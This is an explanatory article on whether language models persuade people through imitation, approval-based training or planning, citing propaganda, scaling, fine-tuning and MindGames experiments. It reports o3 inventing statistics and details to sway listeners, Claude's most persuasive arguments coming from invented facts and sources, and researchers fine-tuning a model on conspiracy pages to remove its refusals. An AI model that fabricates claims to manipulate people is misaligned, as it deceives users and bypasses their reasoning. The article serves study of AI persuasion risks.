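# Persuasion and manipulation by AI systems that imitate or seek approval rather than plan

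## Imitation, approval and planning as routes to influence

Large language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people believe and do by talking with them. Some researchers think advanced AI is dangerous because, while it runs, it searches over possible outcomes and picks the actions that lead to the highest-scoring ones. A model that persuaded people well without this kind of search would be a counterexample, at least for the kinds of harm that persuasion can do.

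The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a recent version of the claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Byrnes asks how an AI could do things that random behaviour would almost never produce, such as founding a company and running it for years, and sees only two answers that work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes thinks such algorithms make mild goals ruthless by default, so that a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught. The other is imitation, in which developers train a system to predict what a skilled human would do and then have it do the same. Byrnes credits the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to imitation, and doesn't expect it to produce ruthlessness by default, because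 the humans the models copy are not ruthless. Cohen and Hutter likewise argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

Both arguments concern catastrophe, and Byrnes grants that other AI problems deserve attention. Even people who are not ruthless flatter, exaggerate and sell things, often in writing, so an AI that imitates human text could learn to do the same.

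### How developers train a language model

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that she has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets because she feels fine. A flattering reply would congratulate her on listening to her body. A factual reply would explain that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so how she feels is a poor guide to it, and urge her to ring her doctor. A third reply would ask what made her stop. Each stage of training changes how likely the chatbot is to give each of these replies.

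Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, much of it from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that token's probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The resulting base model continues documents. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and continued with George W. Bush, then other politicians, an executive order and calendar trivia. Given the woman's message, a base model might well produce a second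 forum post by somebody else who had stopped taking their tablets.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, regardless of how that text affected readers. The data may include a post in which someone admits to a change of mind, but the model learns to predict that post like any other, and a passage that persuaded a thousand people gets no extra weight for having done so. People do copy and repost what moves them, so the data may over-represent effective writing, but human readers made that selection before training began.

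In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on selected examples of good replies, using the same next-token penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the result as a model that imitates ideal responses written by people. Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000 for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones, and at about a million for Tülu 3, a 2024 open model whose examples came mostly from other language models. If the examples include a nurse's patient explanations, the factual reply becomes more likely. This training doesn't use anyone's reactions to the model's own replies.

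Approval-based training brings a reaction in. Raters read two replies to the same message and mark the better one, and developers fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and a standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) turns two scores into the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of one point means that A should win about 73% of the time. Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with, so the quantity they maximise is

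average r − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved and β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model straight from the raters' choices.

If raters like agreement, training on their ratings favours flattering replies. However, the rater is often a hired annotator rather than the user, and scores the reply immediately. In the standard set-up, as Lambert explains, each episode consists of one prompt and one complete reply, which receives a single score and doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Training of this kind doesn't measure what users do later, such as whether a patient takes her tablets the following week. Developers can instead treat a conversation of several turns as one long episode, and they can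 build a reward model that predicts how far a reply will shift a listener's opinion rather than how much a rater will like it, in which case training selects directly for influence.

Newer models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for reaching a checkable answer, for instance in mathematics. This training does not reward influence, but it teaches models to write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them more room to work out consequences. It also complicates the view that imitation supplies nearly all of a model's ability. Lambert agrees that the base model sets most of the potential and that later stages largely draw it out, but he expects this to hold only for lighter training recipes. Only about 5% of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 went to the stages after pretraining, and the share has grown since.

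### Selection in training and planning at runtime

People arguing about persuasive AI often fail to distinguish how training produced a skill, what the model computes as it generates words, and how those words affect the listener. A good experiment can measure the effect of the words precisely without showing what computation produced them.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of the network's internal numbers, but the trained network may or may not run a search of its own. That depends on its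 internal structure, so good results alone do not show that it is an optimizer.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish the incentive to manipulate from the intent to do so. Manipulation here is roughly influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. A system has an incentive to manipulate when doing so would raise its reward during training. It has intent only if it does some reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. A system can have the incentive and never act on it, perhaps because training was too short. It can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating people who had them. They add that the length of time over which training counts rewards matters, because a recommender system cannot get a user addicted in a single step but has more opportunity if it optimizes over many.

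Bee orchids, the genus *Ophrys*, lure male bees and wasps without any planning, by imitating the mating signals of females. Scent attracts the insect first, then the look of the flower, then its feel, according to *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species*, and the deception has to work twice, because the male must pick up pollen at one flower and leave it on another. The likeness can be very close. *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination* describes the flower of *Ophrys speculum*, whose shining blue patch resembles the wings of the female of its pollinator wasp and whose reddish hairs resemble the hairs on her body. A human swindler would need a plan and some idea of the victim to stage such a sequence, but the orchid has no nervous system and represents nothing about bees. Its deception evolved over many generations because plants with more convincing flowers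 left more offspring.

The key compounds in the scent that *Ophrys* orchids use to lure pollinators are often alkenes, a class of hydrocarbon. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found at least traces of alkenes in 18 of 20 related species from ten genera, and concluded that the ancestors of *Ophrys* produced them before the deception evolved. Approval-based training may work on language models in much the same way. A base model can already produce flattery, argument and sales talk because people wrote them, and the raters' choices make some of these more frequent.

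Lures also differ in how well they work. Orchids that use sexual deception get considerably less pollination than those that falsely promise nectar, and far less than those that offer real nectar.

The orchid shows only that influence without planning is possible. It presents the same flower to every passing insect, whereas a chatbot's reply depends on what the user wrote. Language models are also trained on text full of people explaining what they believe, what they want and what changed their minds. A language model could use this material to build a model of its listener, while the orchid has nothing similar to draw on. Whether a language model uses it to plan ahead is an empirical question.

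### Four levels of listener modelling

A listener model is what a system represents about the person it addresses. It can range from a loose association with the person's words to a causal model of their beliefs and wants. Four levels cover the cases that matter here.

| Level | What the system computes about the listener as it speaks | What it does about the tablets |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; everyone gets the same text. | It sends a standard leaflet on blood pressure. |
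| Association | Cues in the listener's words raise the probability of replies that fit them. | "I feel fine" brings up the factual reply, because nurses and doctors in the training text often answer those words that way. |
| One-step prediction | The listener's likely immediate reaction to each of several candidate replies. | It drafts all three replies, estimates how far each will move her towards taking the tablets again, and sends the highest scorer. |
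| Multi-step planning | How each reply would change the listener's beliefs or wants, and what to say next in each case. | It asks the question first, although asking changes nothing by itself. If she answers that the tablets made her dizzy, it suggests that she ask about a different drug; if she doubts the diagnosis, it turns to the evidence. |

The levels describe what a model does at runtime, regardless of how it was trained. Raters may have spent months shaping a model's associations, but the finished model can still only associate. A system at the multi-step level would have what psychologists and AI researchers call a planning theory of mind, which means it would use a causal understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them.

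Transcripts alone seldom show whether a system is imitating, seeking approval or planning. Doctors and helpline volunteers often ask "What made you stop?", so a model could produce the question by association, without planning to use the answer. It is more informative to change the situation so that the woman's answers no longer affect what would persuade her, and see whether the system stops asking. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar test, in which a system gives evidence of planning if it adapts to keep or increase its influence. Failure to adapt is weaker evidence against planning, since a system can also plan badly.

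One-step prediction is hard to classify in the dispute about search. A system that drafts several replies, scores each by its predicted effect and sends the highest-scoring one is doing search as Hubinger and colleagues define it, even if it looks only one move ahead. The search may happen outside the language model, in a separate reward model that ranks the drafts, but the reply the person receives is the product of both. If such a system succeeded, it would show that persuasion does not need long-range planning. A clear counterexample to the claim about search would need a system with no listener model, or one that merely associates.

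### How researchers measure persuasion

Most experiments ask people for their opinion, expose them to the persuader and ask again. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults rate their agreement with political statements on a percentage-point scale before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. In the treatment group, they instructed the model to argue for a set position. They measured the persuasive effect as the treatment group's average opinion afterwards minus that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

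A control group matters because people's answers drift between the first and second time they are asked, and because chatting with a machine may itself change their frame of mind. *DeliberationBench* (2026) controls for both by having a quarter of its participants talk to the chatbot about travel instead of the topic being studied.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports the average attitude change in five groups totalling 835 people. The control group, which had a neutral model, changed by 0.056 on the study's measure. The change was 0.103 with a model fine-tuned on conspiracy material, 0.178 after further fine-tuning on persuasive material, and 0.185 after a final round of preference optimization by a method related to DPO. GPT-4 produced a change of 0.055, which is no larger than the control group's but would look like modest persuasion without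 that comparison.

Subtracting the change in the control group leaves an effect of about 0.129 for the model that went through every stage. Dividing this by the pooled standard deviation of the changes in the two groups, about 0.208, gives roughly 0.6 standard deviations, which can be compared with results on other scales. A standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. The step from fine-tuning to preference optimization added only 0.007, with a standard error of about 0.027, so there is no sign in these averages that the last stage added anything to the effect of imitation. However, the differences between groups varied with people's initial attitudes, which the averages don't show.

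Percentage points are easier to picture than standard deviations. On a 100-point scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of five points equals 0.2 standard deviations. The same shift would be a larger standardized effect among people who mostly agreed with one another to begin with. An average shift of five points could also come from one person in ten moving by fifty while the rest did not move.

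The outcome a persuasion scale measures matters as much as its units. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven studies, whose outcomes include attitude change, support for a policy, intention to act, compliance with a request and ratings of how effective a message seemed. Some of these are closer to behaviour than others. A woman who has stopped taking her tablets might rate a factual reply as convincing and agree that stopping was a mistake, but still not take them. Changes in opinion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants after a month, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

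## Persuasive writing by models trained only to imitate text

### Propaganda from a base model

In December 2021, researchers from Georgetown and Stanford showed American adults propaganda articles, some from real Russian and Iranian campaigns and some written by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. The study, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), used the davinci version of GPT-3, a base model that had only been pretrained. OpenAI later gave similar names to models with different training. Stanford CRFM's *Models* catalogue lists davinci as the original GPT-3, text-davinci-001 as a model fine-tuned on demonstrations written by people, and text-davinci-003 as the product of reinforcement learning with reward models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT,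 confirms that InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its fine-tuning on human data.

OpenAI pretrained GPT-3 on Common Crawl (a huge scrape of the web), WebText2, books and Wikipedia, according to *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023). WebText2 makes GPT-3 a slightly less clear example of pure imitation, because OpenAI assembled it from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Approval helped decide which pages were included, but the model learned to predict them like any other text.

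A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so getting it to write an article takes some care. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story, it often produced replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they solved this by putting three earlier news articles in the prompt, which made another article a likely continuation. Goldstein and colleagues used the same method to generate propaganda. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns. For each topic, they gave davinci one or two sentences stating the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to set the style. They generated three articles per topic and discarded outputs only for being too short or too long.

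Each of the 8,221 respondents first rated how much they agreed with the main claims on four topics without reading anything, and these ratings served as the control. They then read one article on each of the two remaining topics and rated those claims. One claim was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border.

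| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4% | |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | Wrote the articles |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | Supplied the examples and the main point |
| GPT-3, 16 articles | 45.6% | Also removed two that never made the claim |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | Stated the claim plainly and corrected the example articles |
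| GPT-3, edited prompts, best of three | 52.7% | Also kept the most effective article on each topic |

The 43.5% figure is the result for imitation with the least help. It is about four points below the figure for the human articles, and once the researchers removed the two stray articles, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. The 52.7% figure needs more caution because the researchers got it by keeping whichever article had produced the most agreement among respondents. Davinci's training never included this kind of selection by measured effect, and the highest of three noisy averages tends to overstate the chosen article's true effect. The original propaganda had only one article per topic, so it did not benefit from such selection.

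Readers may have been easy to persuade on these subjects. Few Americans probably had firm views about Saudi money for the border wall, so an article asserting it may have been their only source of information. The human-written articles were also a modest standard for comparison, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy and they contained typos and grammatical errors. Still, real campaigns had published them, and davinci came close to matching them.

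A base model can evidently shift opinion even when its replies fall well short of what raters want. In the InstructGPT study, people preferred the approval-trained model's replies to those of GPT-3 with examples in its prompt about 71% of the time, though the prompts were everyday requests rather than requests for propaganda.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* scheduled davinci's withdrawal for January 4, 2024, the month before the propaganda study appeared. Epoch AI's *GPT-3 175B (davinci)* lists its score on a test of school mathematics as 9%, compared with 95% for the best models. The same page lists its time horizon, roughly the length of software task a model can complete half the time, as nine seconds, compared with more than 17 hours for the best model listed. Such a weak system seems unlikely to have worked out an elaborate strategy for its readers, though test scores are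 only indirect evidence of what it computed.

Under the study's design, Davinci had no information about any individual reader, received no reply and had no second turn, and everyone who read a given article read the same words. In terms of the four levels above, it had no model of the particular listener. It may still have represented a typical reader, since predicting what a person will write sometimes depends on whom they are writing for.

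*Generative propaganda* compared articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after a Russian-backed website adopted AI tools. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the site published more after the change, with no loss of credibility or persuasiveness.

### Model size and the flattening curve

A base model from 2020 could nearly match working propagandists, so much larger models might be expected to far surpass them. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. Most participants read one message of about 200 words arguing for one side of a policy question, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. A small group read messages written by human researchers, and a control group read nothing.

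The AI messages came from 24 models. Twenty-two started as openly available base models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers gave all 22 the same supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 general examples of instructions and good replies, and did not train them for persuasion. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models of the time, whose developers had also used approval-based training. Each prompt simply asked for a persuasive argument for the assigned position.

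The 22 models are a less pure case of imitation than davinci. Their fine-tuning used no ratings, but the 10,000 examples came from GPT-4 Alpaca, a dataset with answers written by GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group. (This isn't comparable to Goldstein's 19-point rise, which counts people who crossed into agreement.) The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in size.

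The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), also tests other curves, and one that levels off faster fitted best. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by less than a point. A power law fitted somewhat worse but would allow a gain of perhaps five points. The team had not planned this comparison in advance.

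Comparisons between particular models are more direct evidence about imitation, and two of them give no sign that ordinary approval-based training makes a single message more convincing. In the first, neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had only the shared fine-tuning after pretraining. In the second, a pilot with 2,325 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between versions of Llama-2-7B that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 examples and Meta's own chat version, which had the company's full post-training. A null result in a pilot doesn't prove that the models were equally persuasive.

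Larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they more reliably did what the prompt asked. The researchers scored messages out of three for being in readable English, on the right topic and on the right side of the argument. Models that averaged two or less persuaded nobody, and the leading models scored three. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. Message length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not predict it either.

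That explanation is plausible but not well established, because the team didn't assign the scores at random, and staying on topic may go along with some other skill that nobody measured. A 200-word message to a stranger also leaves little room for planning, so the flattening curve can't show how much planning would add in a long conversation. *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that in later experiments with live conversation, small models fine-tuned for persuasion could match large proprietary ones.

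Even information about the reader may do little to make a single message more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor messages to individual users and found no statistically detectable gain in persuasiveness over generic messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 with access to personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human persuader without it.

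### Training on persuasive arguments

None of these models had special training in persuasive writing. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, by Dalmiere and colleagues, tests what such training adds. The team began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, that had been altered to refuse fewer requests. This model, too, was trained to do more than imitate text, as Stanford CRFM lists two kinds of preference training among the steps behind the closely related Llama 3 Chat. The experiment can therefore show what each later stage added, but not what imitation alone can do.

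Even the altered model refused to make texts more persuasive, so the team first fine-tuned it on conspiracy web pages, which overcame the refusals. They then fine-tuned it on claims paired with persuasive arguments. Both stages used the standard next-token prediction loss. The dataset included how far each argument had shifted its readers' views, but the team did not use this information in fine-tuning, so an argument counted the same however persuasive it had been.

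The last stage, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), is a variant of DPO, and it did use the records. The team paired arguments for the same claim whose effects differed by more than two points on a seven-point scale, and labelled the more effective one the winner. IPO trains the model to raise the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by a fixed factor, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before the stage began. The penalty is the squared distance from that target on a log scale, so it grows equally whether the model overshoots or falls short. At one of the three settings the team tried, the target ratio was about 2.7 times the ratio in the copy.

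Participants read texts on ten political issues, and every group except the control got texts personalized from a questionnaire. Based on the group averages given earlier, fine-tuning on arguments produced a gain of 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage alone. IPO added a further 0.03, which is too small to tell from zero, and GPT-4 scored 0.01 lower than the neutral text.

Several features of the IPO stage could explain the null result without implying that feedback about persuasion is useless:

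- It reused the dataset from the fine-tuning stage, which may already have extracted most of what the arguments had to teach.
- Only three people had rated each argument, and most ratings moved by one point or not at all, so many of the pairs may reflect noise.
- The learning rate was at least ten times lower than in the persuasive fine-tuning, so the model may have changed little.

With groups of about 175, the result is also compatible with a true gain of up to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

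The benefit of fine-tuning shrank as people's initial agreement rose. Compared with the conspiracy model, the fine-tuned model produced an extra shift of 0.146 on the study's measure among people with low initial agreement, 0.075 among those in the middle and 0.019 among those who already mostly agreed. This makes sense, since people who already agree have less room to move. It would be unwise to rely on the equivalent breakdowns for IPO and GPT-4, because they do not match the paper's own group averages. At middling initial agreement, for example, they put GPT-4 0.127 above the control, although the two groups' averages were almost identical.

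The gain of 0.30 from fine-tuning may not measure rhetorical skill alone. In the conspiracy stage, the model learned to turn a title into a web page, and in the next stage it learned to turn a claim into an argument, so some of the gain could come from doing the task properly, as in the scaling study. GPT-4's failure is also odd, because it had a persuasive prompt and the same personal details, GPT-4-Turbo was among the most persuasive models in the scaling study, and the control text, a single sentence stating the claim, should have been easy to beat. The GPT-4 result looks more like a quirk of this set-up than evidence that approval-based training makes models unpersuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, tested one small model, and measured attitudes only immediately after reading.

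### Inherited planning

One could object that all these models got their persuasive skill from people. The propagandists whose articles davinci continued had chosen their claims and framed them for foreign readers. Anthropic researchers had collected the arguments in the Dalmiere study for *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). They asked people to write about 250 words supporting a given claim and promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. Claude models wrote the rest under four prompts, and the prompt that allowed them to invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Someone writing for a bonus thinks about what will persuade readers, and a model trained on the result benefits from that thinking. In every experiment, a person also chose the goal and put it in the prompt.

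I think most of this is right, and it limits what the experiments can show. People had already searched for persuasive wording, and the models learned some of what people found in training. This borrowing would also help explain why no model in the scaling study significantly outperformed the human messages. Because people supplied the goals, the experiments are about misuse and give no reason to expect a model to start persuading anyone unprompted.

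But the dispute is about what a system must compute while it writes, and on that question the objection doesn't change the main finding. Davinci's example articles were about unrelated subjects, so nobody had planned the particular article it produced about drone strikes. It had learned how such articles are usually written. Similarly, a chess player who has memorized an opening can play moves just as good as those of the people who analyzed it, without repeating their analysis.

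Anthropic also found some evidence that a model can write persuasively without being good at predicting what persuades people. Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments about as persuasive as the human ones, but when the researchers asked models to rate how persuasive arguments were, the ratings did not correlate well with people's reactions. The researchers suspected that models favoured their own arguments or agreed too readily with whatever they read, and either bias could hide knowledge that a model does use when writing. Still, models that chose their words by accurately predicting readers' reactions would probably be better judges.

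Byrnes can accept all of this because he already counts imitation as a second route to competence. He argues that imitators won't be ruthless by default because the humans they copy aren't, but this is less reassuring when a prompt asks for propaganda, since the model is then copying propagandists.

The chess comparison also suggests that a persuader that relies on imitation should struggle when success depends on what a particular listener believes, just as a memorized opening stops helping once the opponent plays something unfamiliar. These experiments could not test that, because their readers could not reply.

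## The MindGames experiments: persuading people without finding out what they think

In a conversation, a persuader can find out what the other person knows and wants before choosing an argument. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game called MindGames to test whether language models do this. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) then used the game to compare human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. When the listener was a bot that responded only to relevant facts, and o3 had to find out what the bot knew and wanted, o3 nearly always failed. When the listeners were people, o3 asked them almost nothing but persuaded them at least as often as human persuaders did.

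o3 is a reasoning model, one of the newer kind that work through a problem before answering, so its successes are weak evidence about what imitation alone can do. But it would be more surprising if o3 persuaded people without planning than if davinci did.

### Associative and causal theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's actions in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. Psychologists often test it with the false belief task. In this task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves the marble to a box while she is away. A child is then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The child can correctly answer "the basket" by reasoning that Sally wants the marble and believes it is still there. But the child can also get this answer without attributing any belief to Sally, by using the rule of thumb that people look for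 things where they last saw them.

Moore and colleagues call an understanding of other people associative if it links things anyone can observe, such as where Sally left the marble and where she looks. A causal understanding treats beliefs and desires as the hidden causes of behaviour. The two often predict behaviour equally well, but a causal understanding is more useful for changing it, because it shows which belief to work on. In one experiment with children, a puppet refuses to stroke a kitten because it might scratch. A child who knows that the kitten is both clean and friendly should tell the puppet that the kitten is friendly, since cleanliness has nothing to do with the puppet's worry. Multi-step planning requires this ability, which Moore and colleagues call planning theory of mind, a term they take from the psychologists Ho, Saxe and Cushman.

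A familiar argument or a striking statistic may persuade many listeners whatever they believe. MindGames is designed to prevent this.

### How the game works

A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals on a topic such as AI policy, ocean energy or school lunches. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on three attributes, so there are nine facts. In the AI policy version, the attributes are safety and control, speed of development, and public trust. The listener likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute and wants the proposal with the best total across all three. The persuader sees all nine facts, is instructed to get the listener to choose one particular proposal, and can send eight messages of up to 300 characters.

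The listener lacks four of the facts. Moore and colleagues used a program to generate rounds in which the listener starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want, and would prefer a different unwanted proposal if it knew all the facts. To win, the persuader must reveal two of the missing facts and withhold the other two.

Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the listener likes all three attributes, so each increase counts as +1 and each decrease as −1. The four missing facts below, marked with an asterisk, come from an example in the 2026 paper, and the other five facts are illustrative.

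| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Total at first | Total after the two helpful facts | Total with all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1* | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the listener prefers C. If the persuader mentions only that A speeds up development, A rises to 1 and ties with C. The bot in the first experiment settles ties in favour of whichever proposal it preferred earlier, so it would stay with C. The persuader also has to reveal that C reduces safety, which puts A ahead. But a persuader who goes on to explain what B does for speed and trust raises B to 2 and loses, because the listener then knows everything and the persuader has no facts left to change its choice.

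A different listener might dislike fast development, so the fact about A's speed would count against A. Which facts the persuader should reveal depends on what the listener wants and already knows. In the revealed condition, the persuader can read both on the screen and could win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask questions such as "What do you like and dislike?" and use the answers to work out what to reveal.

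### The chance of winning by luck

A persuader's chance of winning by luck against a strictly rational listener is much lower than one in three. Although the listener chooses between three proposals, both its starting information and the full information lead it to one the persuader doesn't want. Moore and colleagues estimated the chance by imagining a persuader who states n facts at random and may repeat some. Of the nine facts, two help the persuader, two hurt, and five make no difference because the listener already knows them.

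Each statement avoids the harmful facts with probability 7/9, so all n avoid them with probability (7/9)^n. If they do, every statement is a random draw from the seven remaining facts. A particular helpful fact then fails to come up with probability (6/7)^n, and both fail to come up with probability (5/7)^n. The chance of missing at least one is 2(6/7)^n − (5/7)^n, where the subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both are missing. The persuader therefore wins with probability

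P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

With two statements, this probability is about 2.5%, because the persuader rarely reveals both helpful facts. It peaks at about 7.5% (0.221 × 0.340) with six statements and falls to 3.4% by twelve, because the persuader nearly always reveals a harmful fact as well. The formula is a little strict because it counts revealing either harmful fact as a failure. In the round above, revealing one of B's advantages after the two helpful facts would only tie B with A. For the first experiment, the team used a higher chance rate of 10%.

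### A listener that responds only to facts

In the first experiment, the listener was a bot the team calls "naively rational." It believed every fact the persuader disclosed and answered questions truthfully, but it never volunteered anything and ignored any other kind of argument. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, sorted the persuader's messages into disclosures and questions, and the program sent back a scripted reply. The team compared o3 with 124 people recruited online for the 2025 paper, who had played 202 games in the hidden condition and 199 in the revealed condition. o3 played about 200 games in each.

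The table gives the results of this experiment and of the two with human listeners. "Questions" means questions about what the listener knew or valued, and "facts" means disclosures of the game's nine facts. Both are averages per game.

| Listener | Condition | o3 won | People won | o3: questions, facts | People: questions, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | 4.7, 5.3 | 6.1, 2.5 |
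| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | 3.3, 4.0 | 3.4, 2.4 |
| Person in an assigned role | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 0.4, 4.4 | 1.6, 1.9 |
| Person in an assigned role | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 2.2, 3.7 | 1.4, 1.7 |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 0.6, 5.1 | 1.3, 2.6 |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 1.1, 4.9 | 1.3, 1.8 |

When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. People did clearly better, though most of their attempts failed too. Some people never won a game, while a few won every game they played. o3 succeeded about ten times as often when it could see the bot's knowledge and values, but people's average success rate did not improve with the same information.

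Ideally, a player discloses two facts, provided they are the right ones. People disclosed close to two and asked more questions first, whereas o3 disclosed more than five per game. In one hidden game that Moore and colleagues reproduce, o3 began by announcing that proposal A would speed up AI development and raise public trust. The bot disliked both, but o3 didn't ask whether it counted them as benefits until its fourth message. When the bot said that it didn't, o3 argued that faster progress would bring regulation sooner. It then told the bot that A's effect on safety was several times larger than its other effects, although the game includes no information about the size of any effect. The bot ignored this and o3 lost. A human who won a hidden game asked early on what the bot liked and disliked, then pointed out that the rival proposal would raise economic competitiveness, which the bot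 disliked, while the player's own proposal would lower it.

### People as listeners

For the second experiment, the team recruited 152 people to be either persuaders or listeners. Listeners talked to a human persuader or to o3. They received the same kind of instructions as the bot, for example to like safety, dislike speed and not care about trust. They earned a dollar whenever they chose the best proposal by those standards, and persuaders earned a dollar whenever they won. The team analyzed 184 games. In the hidden condition, o3 won 51% of its 43 games and human persuaders won 34% of their 44, a difference that isn't statistically significant. In the revealed condition, o3 won 66% of its 35 games and human persuaders won 35% of their 62, which is a significant difference.

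In the third experiment, which had 79 participants, listeners followed their own values. Before the game, they said in a survey whether they would like each attribute to increase or decrease, and the team used the answers to estimate what they wanted. A persuader could now also win by changing what a listener cared about. In the hidden condition, o3 won 43% of 23 games and people won 37% of 57, which was again not a significant difference. In the revealed condition, o3 won 17 of 18 games (94%), while people won 54% of 48.

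With human listeners in the hidden condition, o3 asked about one question every two games. It still disclosed four or five facts per game, much as it had with the bot, and it added arguments of its own. In a conversation about school lunches, a listener preferred a plan that gave students more choice. o3 replied that the extra options would waste 15–20% of the food and that studies showed too much choice led children to eat less healthily. Neither claim came from the game. After another similar message, the listener wrote "I'm beginning to change my mind". In a game about ocean energy, a listener asked how o3's proposal would help marine life, and o3 described floating turbines with reef-like frames and a fund for restoring kelp beds. It made up these details, since the game specified only whether each proposal would help or harm marine ecosystems.

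### Whether the same messages would have moved the bot

To test whether o3 was winning by choosing the right facts, Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after learning the facts disclosed in each conversation. In the second experiment's hidden condition, those facts would have persuaded the bot in 2% of games, while o3 persuaded the human listeners in 51%. In the revealed condition, the figures were 17% and 66%. In the third experiment, with both conditions combined, they were 12% and 66%. So most of o3's success with people came from something other than revealing the right facts and withholding the wrong ones.

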